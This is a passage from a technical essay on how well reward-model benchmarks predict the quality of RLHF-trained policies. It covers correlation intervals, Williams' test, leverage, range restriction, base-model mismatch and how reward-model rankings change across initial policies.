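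A common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With nine policies, the best of 20 metrics would then need a correlation of 0.87, and the best of 74 would need 0.91. This correction is too strict when metrics overlap. A permutation test can allow for the overlap by repeatedly shuffling the policies' scores, recalculating all 74 correlations, and recording the strongest. The strongest correlation in the real data then has to exceed those from the shuffled data. Better still, a team can choose its metric on one set of policies and report the correlation on another.

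### Comparing two benchmarks on the same policies

Many benchmark papers also claim to predict policy quality better than RewardBench does. Frick and colleagues describe their correlation as "significantly improving upon previous work", but they report no test of the difference. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is not a valid substitute, because the correlations are not independent. Both use the same policies, so if a voter happens to favour one policy, both correlations change. The scores on the two benchmarks are usually related too.

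Machine translation researchers met this problem earlier when comparing automatic measures of translation quality with human judgements. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, pointed out that researchers generally did not test whether a new measure's higher correlation was significant. The field's annual competition has since settled on Williams' test, which uses the correlation of each benchmark with the outcome (r₁ and r₂) and the correlation between the two benchmarks (r₁₂).

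t = (r₁ − r₂) · √[(n − 1)(1 + r₁₂)] / √[2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + ¼(r₁ + r₂)²(1 − r₁₂)³]

where K = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂

The result follows a t-distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. Whether two benchmarks differ significantly can depend on their correlation with each other, so readers need that number as well as each benchmark's correlation with policy quality. Suppose one benchmark has a correlation of 0.8 with the quality of 17 policies and another has 0.6. If the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the difference is significant (p = 0.007). If they have a correlation of only 0.5, it is not (p ≈ 0.22).

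In PPE, for example, accuracy on all the human votes has a correlation of 0.71 with Arena scores, while the metric that compares rankings of language models has a correlation of −0.05. The two metrics have a correlation of 0.19 with each other. Despite the large gap between 0.71 and −0.05, Williams' test for the difference gives a p-value of 0.08. A one-sided test gives 0.04, but it would be appropriate only if the team had predicted in advance that accuracy would correlate better. One of the paper's main findings, that accuracy predicts policy quality and agreement between rankings does not, is therefore of borderline significance even before correcting for the number of metrics.

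Williams' test may also be too weak for this field. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied automatic measures of summary quality, whose correlations with human judgement are often modest. They made a measure worse by giving it only some of the words in each summary, and Williams' test almost never detected the difference. The test had found 81 significant differences among 231 comparisons in a translation competition where correlations averaged 0.9. When they shifted those correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found only three.

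They recommend a permutation test that randomly swaps the two measures' scores for individual summaries and checks how often the swaps produce a gap as large as the real one. Two reward-model benchmarks seldom share test items, so researchers would have to swap whole benchmark scores, one reward model at a time. Nine reward models allow 512 arrangements, which is enough to compute a p-value but doesn't make up for the small sample.

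### Why votes, prompts and pairs are not extra policies

Each reward model supplies only one data point on whether a higher benchmark score leads to a better policy, even in a study with 12,190 votes and 16,038 test items. More test items make the benchmark score more precise, and more votes make the estimate of the policy's quality more precise, but only training a policy with a tenth reward model would add another data point.

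Extra votes would add little to PPE. Its nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and the voting error on each is about 5, so voting error accounts for roughly 8% of the variance between policies. With unlimited votes, the expected correlation would rise from 0.77 to about 0.80, and its interval would still run from 0.29 to 0.96.

Deutsch and colleagues measured the same effect in three datasets, each with summaries of 48 to 100 inputs by 16 to 58 systems. They split the systems and the inputs in half, calculated a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other. They repeated this 1,000 times with each method.

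| What the method treats as variable | Share of intervals containing the other half's correlation, in the three datasets |
|---|---|
| Only the inputs | 58%, 70%, 68% |
| Only the systems | 76%, 81%, 80% |
| Both | 82%, 98%, 94% |
| Fisher's formula | 72%, 87%, 85% |

The team's target of 95% was too strict. The correlation in the second half is also an estimate, so a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. By that standard, Fisher's formula did well on two of the three datasets. Intervals that allowed only for the choice of inputs failed on all three, because more of the uncertainty came from the choice of systems. In a study of reward models, the trained policies correspond to the systems and the prompts to the inputs, so resampling only the prompts will give an interval that is too narrow.

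Resampling both can give a wide interval even with more data points than PPE has. Deutsch and colleagues tested several metrics, including ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that summarization researchers had relied on for years. In the dataset with 16 systems, the interval for one version of ROUGE ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on Kendall's correlation, which is based on the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way. Deutsch and colleagues calculate that this version could be ordering from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems wrongly.

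Counting pairs of policies doesn't enlarge the sample either. Nine policies form 36 pairs, but if policy A is better than B and B is better than C, comparing A with C adds no information. One policy that turns out badly by chance affects eight of the pairs. In simulated experiments, each of ten reward models can serve in turn as the standard for judging the other nine, which yields 90 pairs from only ten reward models.

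### The authors' caveats and the cost of more policies

Frick and colleagues are open about most of these limits. They write that they tested nine reward models with one initial policy and one algorithm, and that their results do not measure downstream performance in all possible cases. They expect that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model, and they ask for further experiments with other methods. Yet in their introduction they make the much stronger claim that the validation will "ensure that iterative improvements on our evaluation will lead to tangible gains" in the trained model, which nine policies cannot ensure. PPE also did not settle the matter for the field, since Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, still describe the correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of optimized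 policies as weak.

The PPE team trained only nine policies because of cost. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena's blog post presenting PPE, says that training a language model against a judge or reward model can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. PPE's validation runs were much smaller.

The team could also have spread the same 12,190 votes over 27 policies and the three unaltered Llama models. This would have required 18 more DPO runs but no more votes. Each Arena score would have had an interval of about 15 points either way instead of 10. If the correlation without voting error is 0.80, the extra noise would have lowered the observed value to about 0.73. But with 27 policies, the interval around 0.73 would run from 0.48 to 0.87, about half as wide as the interval from nine policies.

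## Which reward models are compared

Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality, but it might have been positive with a different selection of reward models. Malik and colleagues published the scores of all 17 reward models and policies in their PPO experiment for RewardBench 2, so anyone can leave some out and see how much the correlation changes.

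### The PPO experiment for RewardBench 2

The team trained 120 reward models, varying the preference data, the training settings and the base model (the language model that becomes the reward model). It selected 17 of them for PPO. Every PPO run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained only to imitate example answers, and used the same pool of prompts and a β of 0.05. The team tried various settings and reported the checkpoint with the best average score on nine tests. Tulu 3 8B SFT itself averages 54.1 on these tests.

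The preference data came from two collections, one of 270,000 pairs assembled for Tulu 3 and one of 80,000 pairs called Skywork.

| No. | Base model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 59.8 |
| 2 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| 3 | Tulu 3 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 59.9 |
| 4 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 59.5 |
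| 5 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 60.1 |
| 6 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| 7 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| 8 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 60.7 |
| 9 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| 10 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| 11 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 22.1 | 54.2 |
| 12 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 38.0 |
| 13 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 54.5 |
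| 14 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| 15 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 56.4 |
| 16 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 57.0 |
| 17 | Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 58.5 |

The first nine reward models belong to the same family as the policy, and their preference data include the collection the PPO prompts came from. The policies trained with them all scored close to Tulu 3 8B DPO, the institute's next version of the model, which scored 60.3.

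The team deliberately spoiled reward models 10 to 12 by flipping preference labels, so that worse answers counted as preferred. Model 12 picks the right answer on 21.9% of the pairs in the original RewardBench, far worse than guessing, and the policy trained with it ended 16 points below where it started.

Reward models 13 to 17 are good by the benchmark's standard but don't match the policy. Three have a different base model from the policy, and two were trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO.

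### Five correlations from one experiment

The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality depends on which of these groups a reader counts.

| Reward models included | Number | Pearson | 95% Fisher interval | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 | −0.04 |
| All except number 12 | 16 | 0.21 | −0.32 to 0.64 | −0.25 |
| All except the three spoiled ones | 14 | −0.72 | −0.91 to −0.31 | −0.72 |
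| The 12 that match the policy, spoiled ones included | 12 | 0.88 | 0.63 to 0.97 | 0.44 |
| The nine that match and are sound | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 | −0.33 |

The experiment yields a strong positive correlation and an equally strong negative one, and both intervals exclude zero. Anyone who saw only the first row would conclude that RewardBench 2 predicts PPO results well, but the third row suggests that a developer should avoid the highest-scoring reward models.

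Malik and colleagues avoid both mistakes. They report that benchmark scores roughly track policy performance among low-scoring reward models, that performance levels off above that range, and that it drops sharply when the reward model and policy don't match. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. They are less careful in their abstract, where they call the benchmark "highly correlated with downstream performance". The same phrase appears in the abstract of *RewardEval*, which is the same paper under another title. It fits the best-of-N results much better than the PPO results.

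### Leverage

Number 12 has a large effect on the first row because its benchmark score is so far from the others. Statisticians measure this with a quantity called leverage:

h = 1/n + (x − mean of x)² / (sum of the same squared distance over all points)

The average leverage in a set of n points is 2/n, which is 0.12 for 17 reward models. Reward model 12 has a leverage of 0.54, and its policy is by far the worst, so it dominates the Pearson correlation. The numerator of Pearson's formula is the sum of each point's distance from the average benchmark score times its distance from the average policy score. Reward model 12 contributes 966 of the total of about 1,118.

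Spearman correlation limits this effect because it uses only ranks, so number 12 is last, one place behind number 11. Across all 17 reward models, the Spearman correlation is −0.04. The gap of 0.76 between the two coefficients is a clear sign that a few extreme points produce the larger one.

A common check is to remove the most extreme point and recalculate the correlation. This check misses the problem among the 12 matched reward models. Without number 12, the correlation is still 0.88, because number 11 becomes the most extreme point. It falls to 0.65 when number 11 is also removed, and to −0.26 when number 10 is removed as well. When several extreme points lie in the same direction, each hides the influence of the others, which is quicker to see in a scatter plot than from a coefficient.

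The spoiled reward models are still useful as controls, because they show that RewardBench 2 gives low scores to reward models with corrupted preferences and that such reward models train poor policies. But developers can reject a reward model that prefers wrong answers without a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. Flipped labels are also an unusual defect. Ordinary weak reward models come from small base models or too little data, and this experiment includes none of that kind that scored below 49.8.

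### Range restriction

Leaving out the spoiled reward models creates the opposite difficulty. The benchmark scores of the 12 matched reward models have a standard deviation of 19.2, and those of the nine sound ones have a standard deviation of 5.9. Comparing only a narrow band of reward models usually weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same, because the differences due to the benchmark score shrink while the random differences between policies do not. This is range restriction. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the weaker correlation follows from the stronger one:

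r(narrow) = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the narrow standard deviation divided by the wide one. Here u is 0.31, and a correlation of 0.88 across the full range would shrink to about 0.51 among the nine. The observed −0.26 is lower still, and its interval stops at 0.49. Range restriction therefore accounts for much of the drop but probably not all of it.

A correlation interval from −0.79 to 0.49 is too wide to rule out a link among sound reward models. The slope is more informative here. The best-fitting line through all 12 matched reward models rises by 0.30 policy points per benchmark point, which would separate the best and worst of the nine by 5.5 points, but their policies differ by at most 1.2. A line fitted to the nine alone has a slope of −0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Even at the top of that interval, ten extra points on RewardBench 2 would improve policy quality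 by only 0.4 points. There may be a link among sound, matched reward models, but in this setup it is too small to matter much, so it is fair to call this saturation.

These nine policies would be hard for any benchmark to rank. Reward models 4 and 7 have the same base model, preference data, learning rate and number of training passes, but their policies differ by 0.8 points, two thirds of the spread among the nine. If that gap is due to chance, most of the order is probably due to chance too.

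The highest-scoring reward model in the PPO experiment scores 72.6 on RewardBench 2, while the top model on the leaderboard scores 84.1. The experiment also used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as Tulu, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. It therefore provides no evidence about the best reward models on the leaderboard.

Choosing reward models whose scores vary widely does not guarantee a strong correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* used 13 reward models chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores. The Spearman correlation between their ranking accuracy and the improvement in the policy stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

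### Reward models that don't match the policy

The five mismatched reward models produce the negative correlation in the third row. They include the three highest-scoring of the 17 models on the benchmark, but their policies are all worse than those of the nine sound, matched models. A developer who picked the top scorer on RewardBench 2 would choose number 13, whose policy scores 54.5, 0.4 points above the initial policy. The best policy, at 60.7, came from number 8, which ranks thirteenth on the benchmark. The selection regret is 6.2 points, almost the entire available gain. Among the 12 matched reward models, picking the top scorer would have led to a regret of only 0.9 points.

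Some of the runs are close to a controlled comparison. Reward models 2, 13 and 14 share their preference data, learning rate and number of passes but differ in base model. Changing the base model from Tulu to Llama Instruct raised the benchmark score by about four points and lowered the policy's average by about five. The same change with Tulu data alone (numbers 4 and 7 against number 15) raised the benchmark score by about ten points and lowered the policy's average by three to four. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty. Mismatched data did less harm, as the policy trained with number 17 was only one point worse than the one trained with number 4.

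The problem also affects three older benchmarks, one of which has two parts. The team scored the same 17 reward models on them, and the correlations with policy quality change in much the same way as on RewardBench 2.

| Benchmark | All 17 | Without the three spoiled ones | Nine sound, matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | −0.10 |
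| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | −0.32 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.12 |
| PPE, checkable answers | 0.78 | −0.72 | −0.44 |

When all 17 reward models are included, RewardBench 2 has the lowest correlation of the five benchmarks, lower even than the original RewardBench, which it was meant to improve on. This ordering means little because it mostly depends on how low each benchmark ranks model 12. The human votes in PPE are the least affected by mismatch, and it would be worth testing whether that holds for new reward models.

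It is not settled why a mismatch should hurt. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They found that the reward models, grouped by base model, slightly favoured answers from their own base model's family. The base model therefore affects the scores, but this does not show that the preference causes the poor PPO results. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *It Takes Two* for studying the reward model and the policy together. In their experiments, the reward model's judgements of the policy's answers conflicted with human preferences 35% of the time. A benchmark score describes a reward model by itself, so it cannot include properties that depend on both the reward model and the policy.

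Whether a validation study should include mismatched reward models depends on who will use the benchmark. Developers who download a reward model from a leaderboard will usually get one built on a different model from their policy, so a study for them has to include mismatches. A laboratory that trains reward models from its own policy needs to know how the matched ones compare. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

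### A case where mismatch did no visible harm

Zhang and colleagues validated CARB, their benchmark of cultural knowledge, with the same initial policy and the same β. They compared 17 reward models from several developers, built on Llama, Qwen, Gemma and other base models, so most did not match the policy. A 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct reward model released by Malik and colleagues produced the best policy on both BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, and OMGEval, a set of open-ended questions. The reward model built directly on the initial policy came eighth on one test and seventh on the other.

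This doesn't refute the mismatch effect, because the training algorithm, prompts and tests were all different, and the winning reward model was much larger than most of its rivals. But it means the advice to match base models rests mainly on one experiment with three reward models, all built on the same mismatched base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

CARB's correlation with the policies' BLEnD ratings also holds when the two weakest reward models are removed, falling only from 0.83 to 0.80. The remaining 15 score from 52 to 70, almost the same span as the nine sound reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment. A benchmark can therefore still predict policy performance over a narrow range of scores if policy quality varies within that range, as it did for cultural knowledge.

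M-RewardBench, the translated version of RewardBench and the rival benchmark in that study, has a correlation of only 0.15 with the BLEnD ratings. One reward model scored 31.0 on it, much worse than guessing, but did well on CARB and trained one of the better policies. Its row in the published results has the same name as another row with quite different scores, so it isn't clear which reward model it is, and a fault in the scoring seems possible. Without that row, the correlation for M-RewardBench rises to 0.59. CARB still does better, at 0.82, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.02 under Williams' test. The paper's conclusion that CARB better predicts cultural knowledge still holds, but its description of M-RewardBench as only weakly related to the outcome depends on one doubtful score.

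### R-Align and the policy that collapsed

A more consequential example comes from *R-Align*, which studies generative reward models that write out a comparison of two answers before giving a verdict. The paper's "fidelity score" counts a verdict only if it is correct and Gemini 3 Pro judges that the written reasons agree with a reference explanation. Label accuracy, the usual measure, counts every correct verdict. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the paper reports that the correlation with policy quality was 0.947 for the fidelity score and 0.366 for label accuracy.

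The team used PPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The reward model compared each of the policy's answers with a fixed reference answer and gave +1 if it judged the policy's answer better and −1 if not. Six of the seven reward models were Qwen3 models, three with 8 billion parameters and three with 14 billion. At each size, one had no further training, one was trained to give correct verdicts, and one was trained to give correct verdicts for the right reasons. The paper reports the average score on eight tests for the policies trained with these six. The seventh reward model, RRM-32B, came from another team, and the paper shows its policy's decline only as a curve.

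| Reward model | Label accuracy on HelpSteer3 (%) | Fidelity score on HelpSteer3 (%) | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
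| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 (inferred) |

The last figure is inferred from the paper's six published correlations, which cover two measures on three benchmarks. Assuming an average of 54.8 for the seventh policy reproduces five of them almost exactly and gives 0.89 instead of the published 0.92 for the sixth. The correlations must therefore come from seven policies, one of which finished barely above the initial policy's 53.9.

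Without RRM-32B, the two measures look much more alike.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy: six policies | Label accuracy: as published | Fidelity score: six policies | Fidelity score: as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

RRM-32B produces a very bad policy, which weakens the correlation between label accuracy and policy performance but strengthens the correlation for fidelity score. Its label accuracy is close to average, so its policy falls well off the trend line. Its fidelity score is the lowest by nine points, which puts the same policy at the end of the line and gives it a leverage of 0.57, twice the average for seven policies. On HelpSteer3, Williams' test for the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.07 with all seven policies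 and about 0.6 without RRM-32B's.

RRM-32B and the untrained Qwen3-14B differ by less than one percentage point in label accuracy on all three benchmarks, yet the policy trained with one improved steadily, while the policy trained with the other collapsed. This one pair of runs is enough to show that similar label accuracy does not guarantee similar policy performance.

The evidence that the fidelity score predicts collapse is much weaker. Only one policy collapsed, and its reward model, RRM-32B, differed from the other six in size, developer and training as well as in the quality of its reasoning. The other six all belonged to the same model family as the policy, so a mismatch like the one in the RewardBench 2 experiment could also explain the collapse. The team also built the fidelity score from their own explanation of the collapse, which they reached by examining RRM-32B's reasoning.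 They then included the same policy in the correlation that validates the score, although it can't serve as an independent test of a hypothesis it suggested.

The team's controlled comparison is better evidence than the correlation. At both sizes, adding reasons to the training raised label accuracy on HelpSteer3 by less than one point over training on verdicts alone, while the policy improved by more than two points. That supports supervising the reasons. However, the larger model's label accuracy on RewardBench 2 also rose by 3.9 points, so better verdicts may explain part of its policy's improvement. The other comparison is less favourable, because training the 14-billion-parameter model on verdicts alone lowered its fidelity score by more than four points, yet its policy became slightly better. With the smaller model, the fidelity score rose a little and the policy became slightly worse.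 These differences are small enough to be noise, but they do not fit the pattern expected from a correlation of 0.95.

The paper also scores RM-R1-DS-32B, another generative reward model, which has a label accuracy of 73.2% on HelpSteer3 and a fidelity score of 36.1%, lower than that of any of the six Qwen3 reward models. If the fidelity score predicts policy performance as well as the published correlations imply, a policy trained with RM-R1-DS-32B should perform worse than the policies trained with those six. Training that policy would have been an easy new test of the fidelity score, but the paper reports no such run.

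## Whether the result holds for another algorithm or starting model

Developers rarely repeat the exact setup of a validation study. They start from another policy, use another algorithm, or skip training and use the reward model to choose among finished answers. A correlation found in one setup carries over to another only if the same reward models do well in both. Two teams have published enough scores to check this, and the ranking of the reward models often changes between setups.

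### Best-of-N as a substitute for training

In the best-of-N experiment for RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each of the 113 reward models picked from the same 16 answers, so differences in their results came only from their choices. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results on the seven tests (95% Fisher confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91).

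That interval is too narrow, because many of the 113 reward models are closely related ones that the team trained itself, and some differ only in learning rate or number of training passes. But even if the 113 gave only as much information as 20 unrelated reward models, the interval would run from 0.70 to 0.95. This is good evidence that RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results. That is unsurprising, since both tasks consist of picking the best of several finished answers.

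The result also depends on which model wrote the answers. The team tried three stronger models and rejected them because too many of their 16 answers were correct. If 90% of the answers are correct, picking at random scores 90%, and a perfect reward model can add only ten points. A weaker model suited an experiment that needed a wide spread of results, but developers often apply best-of-N to strong models, for which the correlation may well be lower.

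Benchmark accuracy does not always predict best-of-N results either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studies reward models for images and captions. Retraining one of these models on checked answers from the policy improved its choice of captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper advises anyone choosing a reward model to test how well it picks from their own policy's samples.

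The 17 reward models in the PPO experiment for RewardBench 2 allow a direct check of whether best-of-N can substitute for training. Malik and colleagues published a best-of-16 result for each of them, and both experiments started from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The table gives Pearson correlations calculated from those scores.

| Reward models included | Benchmark and best-of-16 | Benchmark and PPO | Best-of-16 and PPO |
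|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Without the three spoiled ones | 0.65 | −0.72 | −0.54 |
| Nine sound, matched ones | 0.71 | −0.26 | −0.11 |

Best-of-16 identifies the spoiled reward models, as any reasonable test would. Among the other 14, the three reward models with the best best-of-16 results trained the three worst policies. All three have Llama Instruct as their base model, and that mismatch does harm in PPO but not in best-of-16, where the reward model only picks from finished answers. A team that used best-of-16 to avoid running PPO would therefore have recommended the three of these 14 reward models that were worst for training.

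### Thirteen reward models and four initial policies

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by Shang, Strauss and colleagues, shows the effect of changing only the initial policy. The team trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, for a total of 156 runs. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to a prompt (here, four) and compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Every run made two passes over the same 9,808 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with a β of 0.01. The team measured how much each policy improved using a gold reward model, ArmoRM.

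The next table shows the average improvement over three runs for four of the 13 reward models, with each one's rank among the 13 in brackets. Improvements can be compared only within a column.

| Reward model | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | OLMo-2-1B-SFT | Qwen3-1.7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.374 (1) | 0.457 (1) | 0.218 (11) | 2.257 (1) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.329 (2) | 0.403 (3) | 0.275 (2) | 2.011 (12) |
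| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.290 (3) | 0.402 (4) | 0.266 (3) | 2.207 (4) |
| internlm2-1.8b | 0.220 (13) | −1.945 (13) | 0.281 (1) | −0.969 (13) |

Training with the reward model internlm2-1.8b produced the best OLMo policy but caused two of the other policies to collapse. A GPT judge preferred the trained Llama 1B policy to the untrained model in only 0.9% of comparisons, so the collapse is not an artifact of scoring with ArmoRM. A validation study that used only OLMo would have ranked internlm2-1.8b first.

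Across all 13 reward models, the rankings for the two Llama policies have a Spearman correlation of 0.78, and their correlations with the Qwen ranking are 0.57 and 0.65. The OLMo ranking is nearly unrelated to the rest, with correlations of 0.13, 0.24 and −0.23. Chance accounts for part of the disagreement, because many reward models were almost tied. For example, nine of them improved the Llama 3B policy by 0.268 to 0.290. But chance can't explain why internlm2-1.8b ranked first once and last three times, since its results varied little between repeated runs.

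These disagreements limit what any benchmark can achieve if it gives each reward model a single score. If two rankings have a Spearman correlation of ρ with each other, no third ranking can correlate above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. For OLMo and Qwen that limit is 0.62, and more test items or better labels can't raise it.

Changing the prompts had less effect, at least in the one case the team tried. When the team retrained the Llama 1B policy on prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the new ranking of the reward models had a correlation of 0.80 with the old one.

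### Why a reward model can suit one policy and ruin another

Shang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. They analyse a simplified policy that answers one prompt from a fixed list. In the simplest case, where the policy can adjust each answer separately, training changes an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

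Under this rule, errors hardly matter on answers the policy rarely gives. If the policy gives an answer once in 10,000 times and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above average, the push towards it is 0.0001. An answer with a probability of 0.2 and a score half a point above average gets a push of 0.1, a thousand times as strong. An error is also usually harmless if the wrong score is still below the policy's average, because training then pushes the answer down anyway. The exception is an error that gives the best answer a low score.

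Some reward-model errors even help. In one of the team's examples, the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, and the remaining answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is 0. Training on the true rewards pushes the mediocre answer up at a rate of 0.4 and the best answer at only 0.05, so the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time and can take a long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the average drops to −0.9, the push on the best answer rises to 0.095, and the push on the mediocre answer becomes −0.05. The policy then moves straight to the best answer, even though the reward model is less accurate.

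Both the probabilities and the average score depend on the policy, so the same error can be harmless for one policy and serious for another. The spread of a reward model's scores, which affects how fast a policy learns, also depends on which answers the policy gives.

The analysis assumes exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model. Its guarantee about rare answers also weakens exponentially with training time, because long training can make a rare answer common. Errors that are harmless after two passes over the prompts may therefore cause harm after ten.

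### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a new measure. Harm-aware accuracy gives credit wherever ordinary ranking accuracy does, and also wherever every rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, which the team estimates from ten sampled answers:

highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's average score)

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer 1.0 and the rejected answer 1.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error. If the initial policy's ten answers average 2.0, harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct, because training would push both answers down. If a weaker policy's answers average 0.5, it counts as an error again, because training would push the rejected answer up faster than the preferred one if both were equally common. A reward model's harm-aware accuracy therefore depends on the policy.

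To compare the measures, the team used Spearman correlation and selection regret, which it expresses as a percentage:

regret = 100 · (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best

Regret is (R_best − R_chosen) / R_best, where R_best is the largest improvement that any of the reward models produced and R_chosen is the improvement from the one with the highest accuracy. In the PPO experiment for RewardBench 2, choosing the benchmark's top reward model lost 6.2 of a possible 6.6 points, a regret of 94%. Regret can exceed 100% if the chosen reward model makes the policy worse. Choosing internlm2-1.8b for the Llama 1B policy would give a regret of 526%.

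The table below gives both figures for each initial policy, recalculated from the published results. The first two measures use 500 of the training prompts, and the third uses RewardBench 2. All three use preference labels from ArmoRM.

| Initial policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 (regret 26%) | 0.29 (0%) | −0.24 (28%) |
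| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 (18%) | 0.39 (0%) | −0.40 (24%) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 (16%) | −0.18 (22%) | −0.89 (25%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.18 (6%) |

No correlation reaches 0.4, and half are negative. The team describes robust evaluation of reward models as an open problem, which is fair given these figures.

The paper's claim that harm-aware accuracy usually predicts better should be more cautious. The measure noticeably improves the correlation for the two Llama policies but makes almost no difference for the other two. Williams' test, applied to the ranks, gives a p-value of about 0.06 for the Llama 1B policy, which has the largest improvement of the four, and about 0.5 for the Llama 3B policy. All four comparisons also use the same 13 reward models, six of which are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

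The drop in regret to zero is even less robust. Ordinary accuracy ranks Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B first, while harm-aware accuracy ranks GRM-Llama3.2-3B first for three of the policies. GRM happens to be the best reward model for both Llama policies, but it leads in harm-aware accuracy by two prompts out of 500 for one and four for the other. For OLMo it leads by one prompt, and choosing it over OffsetBias raises regret from 16% to 22%.

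The comparison with RewardBench 2 is more consistent. For all four policies, accuracy on the benchmark correlates less with improvement and has higher regret than accuracy on the training prompts. ArmoRM labelled both sets, so the difference must come from the benchmark's prompts and answers. For OLMo, the correlation is −0.89, and even with only 13 reward models its confidence interval, about −0.97 to −0.67, excludes zero. Reward models that did better on RewardBench 2 tended to improve this policy less. The other three correlations are compatible with zero.

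Developers can label a few hundred pairs of answers to their own training prompts for much less than the cost of a training run. Such labels predicted improvement better than the public benchmark did, though still poorly. Lu and colleagues built SEAM, a measure that estimates the discrepancy between a reward model and a policy on particular training data. Using it to filter the data improved RLHF results by 4.5%. Like harm-aware accuracy, SEAM can't provide a single ranking for a public leaderboard, because it scores a reward model and policy together.

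### Changing the algorithm

There is less evidence about changing the training algorithm while keeping the same policy. Shang and colleagues say they saw similar results with GRPO, but they give no figures. GRPO is also similar to RLOO, since both score a group of newly sampled answers and favour those above the group's average. Agreement between the two would not show that a ranking also holds for DPO.

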